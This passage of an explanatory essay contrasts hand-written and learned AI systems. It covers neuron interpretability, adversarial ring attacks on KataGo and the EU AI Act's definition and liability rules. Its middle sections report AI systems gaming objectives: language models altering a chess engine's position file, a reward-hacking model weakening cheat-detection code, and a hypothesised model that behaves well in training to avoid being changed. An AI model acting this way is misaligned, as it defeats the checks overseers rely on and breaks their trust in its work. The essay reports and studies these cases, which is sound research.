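People can also study what a network has learned without proving anything about it. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict human chess concepts, many taken from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, from AlphaZero's activations. The probes found many of these concepts, although AlphaZero was trained without human games.

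The team also approximated AlphaZero's scores at different stages of training with a weighted sum of the pieces on the board. Over training, the weights moved toward the values that Shannon had copied from chess manuals. Material explained much of the score early in training, while mobility and king safety became important later. This method can find only concepts that somebody has already named. Like any probe, it also does not show that the network uses them.

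In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unnamed concepts in AlphaZero's network. They searched for patterns of activation that separated the lines AlphaZero preferred from the inferior ones it had considered, and kept those that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions for each concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four improved. Four players are too few to establish how well such teaching works in general, but the study did turn knowledge in a network's weights into something people could use. The concepts remained hard to put into words, a problem much like the one Samuel had with his checkers experts.

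### What a single neuron does

Both studies looked for patterns across many units because a single unit, or neuron, often seems to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the mixed concepts into more readable features.

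Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people misread the famous examples. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata describes another neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call them unrelated.

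A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate half of the neuron. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons readable, but it studied an older model, GPT-2 XL. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is therefore not a like-for-like comparison, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. Most of the apparent change would therefore remain on the same network, though it depends partly on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose, according to IBTimes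 UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

Using a description of a neuron to predict when it fires is a better test than just labeling the neuron, because a wrong description will predict badly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a newer Qwen model. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time, though the test was not very hard because the alternative was random text. When the researchers switched a neuron off and put back activations simulated from its description, they regained 73% of the recoverable performance loss where the neuron was firing strongly. They also report that some neurons mix concepts.

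Neurons appear to mix unrelated concepts less when they are judged by their effects instead of by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron that fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's calculations as the features from sparse autoencoders.

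Facts are more spread out in a learned model than in a written database. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. In Dietterich's Prolog database, someone could remove the fact that Homer is a man by deleting one line.

A readable neuron is also a very small part of a large calculation. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but usually a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every one of these neurons had a perfect label, a reader would still have to work out what they do together.

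Nanda's main worry, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being sure they have understood all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a harmful plan only when it fires together with one for socks. Hand-written programs can surprise people too, as Turing found, but a programmer can define what a variable means and make the rest of the code use it that way. Nobody defines a neuron's meaning like this, so any label people give it is a hypothesis.

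### How superhuman Go programs lost

KataGo plays Go far better than any person, yet it loses to an attack that people can learn. The attacker lets KataGo's stones form a ring and then surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps treating these stones as safe until it is too late to save them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that a Go expert on the research team learned the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs. The attacking program could beat KataGo even when KataGo ran up to 10 million simulations per move.

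In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) call the attacker's strategy weak and degenerate, and note that people can easily teach a novice to counter it. They examined three ways of teaching KataGo to defend against it.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, and from December 2022 started a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from hand-written positions that contained such rings. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker, so Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers. One still used rings. Another led KataGo to give away two stones expecting to take one back, when a rule against repeating positions forbade the recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though it has a hand-made input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

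For another defence, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. By the end, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but not the last one in the series or a new one trained separately:

| KataGo's training | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (2022) | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions added (December 2023) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
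| Ring positions added (December 2023) | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More positions from both new attacks (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim. Retraining stopped known attacks, made new ones less reliable when KataGo searched a lot, and probably narrowed the range of attacks that work. But human players find the successive rings much alike and about equally easy to answer. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

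The researchers also replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a transformer and trained a new program to professional level. It also lost to ring attacks, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. They suspect self-play. A program that plays only opponents like itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share. A high Elo rating doesn't reveal such a mistake if none of the rated opponents exploits it.

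### A fault in hand-written software

Hand-written software also fails outside the conditions its programmers had in mind, as MYCIN-style expert systems often did. For example, the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions and colleagues, 1996) traced the loss to guidance software written for Ariane 4. The program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format whose largest value is 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason.

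The programmers had identified seven conversions that might overflow. To save computing time, they protected only four, because the values in the other three seemed safely limited, as they were on Ariane 4. The board could name the faulty operation within weeks, and a single check on the size of the number would protect against every value that was too large.

The difference between the two repairs matters more than the fact that both systems failed. People understand KataGo's mistake well enough to explain it to a beginner, but nobody knows which weights to change to correct it. They can only train the network on examples and hope it generalises from them. A programmer might do better by adding a hand-written check, outside the network, for rings, as Stockfish's developers did for bishop endings, though such a check would probably miss the two-stone gift.

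Language models pose the same problem when developers want to remove dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that others had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Developers who test a model only by asking it questions could easily mistake hidden knowledge for removed knowledge. Filtering the training text, as in *Deep Ignorance*, avoids this problem, but developers have to know in advance what to exclude.

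### Wrong objectives

The failures described so far came from a lack of skill. A system can also be very good at pursuing the wrong goal, as Wiener warned, even if it has no trained network.

Lenat's Eurisko rated its heuristics partly by the discoveries they had contributed to. *EURISKO* describes a new heuristic that quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating. At first Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this kind of fault difficult to prevent, and eventually protected part of the program's code from modification.

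Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected similar cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. One program repaired faulty software by making random changes and keeping those that passed a set of tests, which compared the software's output with a file of correct answers. One variant passed by deleting the file, which left the tests with nothing to compare its output to. People had written the whole search procedure, and it found a flaw in the objective because exploiting it was the easiest way to a high score.

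Trained models do this too. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues asked language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer it ran on. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, sometimes altered the file that stored the position so that the engine would resign, though nobody had suggested it. Older models such as GPT-4o did this only after a hint that ordinary play would not work.

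The instruction to win did not forbid changing the file, just as the bottle factory's instructions did not forbid making unsalable bottles. A plain chess engine could not have cheated this way, because its program lists only legal moves. The language model could take far more actions, which gave it far more ways to satisfy the instruction's literal wording.

### Goals that training did not intend

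Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a learned system may also acquire a goal that differs from the objective it was trained on. Training keeps whatever produces good results on the training examples. This may sometimes be a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, as the Sokoban networks do when they plan a route. Because training selects networks only by their behaviour, it can keep one whose goal leads to the right behaviour in training but to different behaviour in new conditions.

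The argument extends to a more troubling case, in which a network has a different goal that reaches beyond the current task and can detect that it is being trained. It might then perform well in training to avoid being changed, and pursue its own goal later. Good results in training would not be evidence against this. Hubinger and colleagues presented it as a risk for future systems and did not show that training usually produces such networks.

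Experiments soon supported the simpler form of the argument. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so it had kept its skills but applied them to the wrong goal.

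"Get the coin" and "go to the end" fitted the training levels equally well, just as the rules about material and king safety fitted the same chess results. The network's inductive bias led it to learn the wrong one. The team greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels. This repair is easy once someone knows which two things the training data doesn't distinguish.

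In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a language model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. Because the reward was faulty, as in Eurisko, the model learned to cheat, for example by ending a program with a success signal before the tests had run.

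But the model also began to behave badly in situations where nobody had rewarded bad behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the code 12% of the time. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour mostly did not spread. The rewards were the same in both cases, so rewards alone cannot explain what the model learned.

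Developers may be able to catch some unintended behaviour by looking inside a model. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of specially trained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted. These included backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a trigger is present. The result is useful, but the auditor had an unmodified version for comparison, and researchers had deliberately chosen the behaviours. An aim that developed gradually during training might be harder to isolate.

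### Which risks come from learning

Eurisko and the repair program show that any optimiser can exploit a flawed objective. The stronger the search, and the more actions it can take, the more likely it is to find the flaw. Learning adds to this risk mainly by producing stronger and more versatile optimisers.

Speed can turn an ordinary programming mistake into a disaster. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the trading firm Knight Capital, staff failed to install new code on one of eight servers, and an old, unused part of the program started running again on that server. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The program was entirely hand-written, and a careful reader could presumably have found the problem, but the staff did not work out what was happening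 soon enough, which is the difficulty Wiener had described.

Size only partly explains why a system is hard to read. The ACAS Xu table is hundreds of times larger than the networks that replaced it, and no inspector could read it all, but each entry refers to a particular situation, so someone can correct one without disturbing the others. In the networks, changing a single weight can affect the advice in a great many situations. Learned weights don't always have such wide effects, since each of Logistello's applies to only one arrangement of discs. The difficulty arises when training decides what the internal parts represent, as well as how much they count.

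Unintended goals depend more directly on learning. A hand-written objective may be wrong, but people can read it in the code and criticise it. A trained system also has a written training objective, but its behaviour may follow a different goal even when that objective is correct, as happened in CoinRun. Finding the error requires a test in which the two goals lead to different actions. In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough. For a language model trained on trillions of tokens, nobody has a list of everything that happened to occur together in the data, so it is harder to know what to test.

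## How European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models but not other software. Companies that violate its prohibitions can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover, so they need to know whether a program counts as an AI system. That depends partly on whether people wrote the program's rules.

### The definition

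Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It "may" also adapt after release, so learning during use is optional and a network with frozen weights can qualify.

Most of the AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes very little software. Villalobos-Quesada points out in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (2026) that a spell checker or a tax calculator also runs on a machine, has an objective and produces outputs that influence something. That leaves autonomy, for which the Act sets no minimum, and inference to distinguish AI systems from such programs.

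Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes two kinds of systems that infer: those that use machine learning and those that work from encoded knowledge, such as expert systems. But it excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". People write the rules of an expert system too, and the law blog Data Protection Report calls this an apparent contradiction.

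One could try to reconcile the two passages by asking whether a program's rules state its output or the program has to work it out, but this is only a difference of degree. MYCIN had to find and combine several rules before it could recommend a drug. A payroll program just multiplies overtime hours by a fixed rate, but it also has to work out each employee's pay, since nobody wrote that down.

### The Commission's guidelines

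The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. Paragraph 39 lists the techniques that work from encoded knowledge, including knowledge bases, expert systems and "search and optimisation methods".

The Commission then describes systems outside the definition:

- **Optimization aids (paragraphs 42–45).** These speed up or approximate established methods, sometimes with machine learning. In one example, a trained model estimates the behaviour of clouds inside a conventional weather simulation.
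- **Basic data processing (46–47).** An example is a database query for all customers who bought a product last month.
- **Classical heuristics (48).** The example is a chess program that uses minimax and a heuristic evaluation function.
- **Simple predictions (49–51).** An example is using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

The Commission leaves out the chess program because the program can assess positions without first learning from data. But the expert systems in paragraph 39 don't learn from data either, and minimax is a search method.

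### Four systems

| System | Reasons to include it | Reasons to exclude it | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expert system, such as MYCIN | Paragraph 39 gives early medical expert systems as an example | People wrote all the rules | Inside |
| Deep Blue | Search is on the list in paragraph 39, and some weights came from data | It closely matches the example in paragraph 48 | Probably outside |
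| Stockfish before 2020 | The same, with much more tuning on game results | It also resembles that example | Unclear |
| Stockfish today | It scores positions with a trained network | Paragraph 42 exempts some learned shortcuts | Inside |

The medical expert system is a fairly easy case, because the Commission describes almost exactly this kind of program. The only difficulty in the guidelines is that paragraph 55 refers in passing to "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from expert systems that are AI.

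Deep Blue fits the example in paragraph 48 so well that Data Protection Report took that example to be a real, ground-breaking chess computer. But people did not define all of Deep Blue's rules. Its opening bonuses came from experts' games, which also guided some of its weights. Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a threshold for how much of a program has to come from data.

The same gap makes the old Stockfish harder to classify. Its developers wrote the evaluation terms themselves but tuned the weights on the results of many games. Recital 12 mentions deriving models from data as a form of inference, and the tuning arguably did this. If so, a website whose owner picks a layout by testing two versions on visitors might also qualify, and lawmakers can hardly have intended that.

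Today's Stockfish looks like a clear case of supervised learning, and it doesn't matter that the network stays fixed during play. A lawyer could still cite paragraph 42, which exempts "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies" that speed up optimization. In Dietterich's terms, training the network is symbol-level learning, which adds only speed. Paragraph 45 probably defeats this argument, because there the Commission distinguishes adjustments that improve computational performance from adjustments to a system's decision-making model, and the network is a large part of how Stockfish decides.

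If these answers are right, MYCIN is an AI system and Deep Blue is not, although Deep Blue contained more learned knowledge. This classification makes no practical difference for chess programs, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. It can have major consequences for software used in medicine or lending.

### A disputed case: logistic regression

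Logistic regression is a common way to estimate a probability from several facts about a person:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

The part in brackets is a weighted sum like the toy chess program's, with a constant $w_0$ added. Villalobos-Quesada examined SPIDeRR, a system of this kind that estimates the chance of a rheumatic disease from a questionnaire. Researchers chose the symptoms, and training determined the weights, which then stay fixed. She found that the system clearly inferred something during development but little or nothing in use, when a person could do the sums by hand. She could not settle whether it is an AI system.

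In paragraph 42, the Commission places systems that accelerate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression" outside the definition. Data Protection Report, commenting on the February version, thought this might exempt regression itself, which lenders and insurers would welcome. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant only tools that make regression run faster. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, also reads the exemption narrowly. It argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that regression used to decide who gets public benefits is within the Act, because training then adjusts a decision-making model. The narrow reading makes more sense, since fitting weights to data is the simplest form of machine learning and recital 12 includes machine learning by name.

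### Criticism and defence

ICCL also objects to the Commission leaving systems out because their method has been in use for many years or because a basic statistical rule could perform as well. The age of a method is indeed a poor guide to whether a decision made with it could harm someone. Performance is a slightly better test, because a program that only computes an average is easy to check, but the Commission sets no performance threshold.

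In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) warn that companies could exploit an exemption for rule-based systems, especially when the rules contain results from machine learning. With the toy chess program, for example, a company could train the mobility weight, find that it should be 0.5, and type 0.5 into a new program as a rule. The Commission would presumably answer that development counts as well as use, but an inspector would need development records to see that the weight had been trained.

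Meinel and colleagues propose "limited controllability" as a better sign of an AI system than technical complexity. Their example of fairly simple software with high-risk results is COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Their criterion is closer to Wiener's concern, but control is also a matter of degree, since Deep Blue's team could change any of its weights and still not know its next move.

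The Commission's defence is that nobody can list every AI system in advance, so each one has to be judged on its own architecture and functions. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”*, agrees that no sharp line is possible and compares the problem to copyright, where courts have never fixed the boundary between an idea and its expression. It finds the guidelines opaque but doubts that this matters much, because the systems used for the most heavily regulated purposes will often clearly be AI. SPIDeRR and COMPAS are reasons to doubt that. Villalobos-Quesada also accepts case-by-case assessment, but reports that the uncertainty already leads organisations to treat simple statistical tools as AI to be safe.

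Once the Act classifies a system as high-risk, the source of its knowledge matters again. Under Article 10, developers of a trained system have to meet quality standards for their training, validation and testing data. For a system built without training, the standards apply only to the test data. The developers of a modern MYCIN would therefore not have to meet these standards for the patient records its experts used to write their rules.

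### Revisions and court cases

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation whose final text (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps the definition of an AI system but delays the main obligations for high-risk systems. Those obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission also consulted until June on draft guidelines for high-risk systems. These also cover the definition of an AI system, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

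The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has asked the Court of Justice several questions about the Act. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), a customer disputes automatically calculated telephone charges, and the questions concern the right to an explanation. In December 2025, the Court rejected a further request in the same dispute because it lacked information (order in *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

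A third request concerns software that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters. The Bulgarian court wants to know whether the software is a high-risk AI system when a judge relies on the expert's report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending. It notes that the relevant category, read literally, covers tools for judicial authorities, and an expert is not a judicial authority. The Court could therefore answer without deciding what "infers" means.

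### Matthias's responsibility gap

Someone may still have to answer for the harm a system causes, whether or not the Act covers that system. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it works and can control it. The programmer of a conventional machine and an operator who follows its manual both meet this condition. When a machine changes its own behaviour through experience, its maker and operator can no longer predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

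Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

People still choose to release the machine. A maker who cannot predict its behaviour usually knows that, and can test it further, limit what it can do or keep it off the market. Deborah Johnson argued similarly in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the duties people decide to attach to building and using the technology. This argument works well when the general kind of harm is foreseeable, as it is with a self-driving car that might hit a pedestrian, even if nobody can say which one. It works less well for a kind of harm that nobody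 thought to test for.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility: blame for a wrong, the duty to explain a decision, the public accountability of officials and the duty to prevent future harm. They argue that gaps in responsibility can also appear with systems that do not learn. Wiener's point about speed supports this argument, because it also applies to hand-written rules. Learning still adds to the problem, because the maker of a trained system may be unable to work out why it behaved as it did, even afterwards.

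### Liability for products that keep learning

Product-liability law avoids part of Matthias's problem because an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while its 1985 predecessor still covers older ones. The new directive treats all software as a product, so a court does not have to decide whether a program "infers".

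Suppose a robot mower learns from its work to cut closer to the edge of a lawn, then injures a child. Under the 1985 directive, the maker could argue that the mower was safe when it left the factory and became dangerous only later. Under the new directive, a court deciding whether the mower is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The maker also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared later if it came from software, or from a missing safety update, within the maker's control. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, whereas Matthias treated unpredictability as a reason to excuse the maker.

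The new rules also help injured people prove their claims. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the defect exists once the injured person has shown that it is likely.

Makers keep one defence that resembles Matthias's argument. They can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control, although member states may restrict this defence. It is unclear how a court would apply it to a trained network. KataGo's developers could not have listed every position in which it would fail, but researchers found a family of failures once they looked.

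Compensation does not settle who deserves blame. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argued that people also want to punish someone for serious harm, and that when an autonomous machine causes the harm, there may be no suitable person to punish. The directive covers only certain losses, mainly death, injury, and damage to property or private data. Someone refused a loan by a faulty scoring system would have to rely on other law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue when AI causes harm through someone's fault. As Parsa notes, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

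Free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, which would probably protect Stockfish's volunteers. A company that sold a chess-playing robot with Stockfish built in could be liable if the robot injured an opponent.
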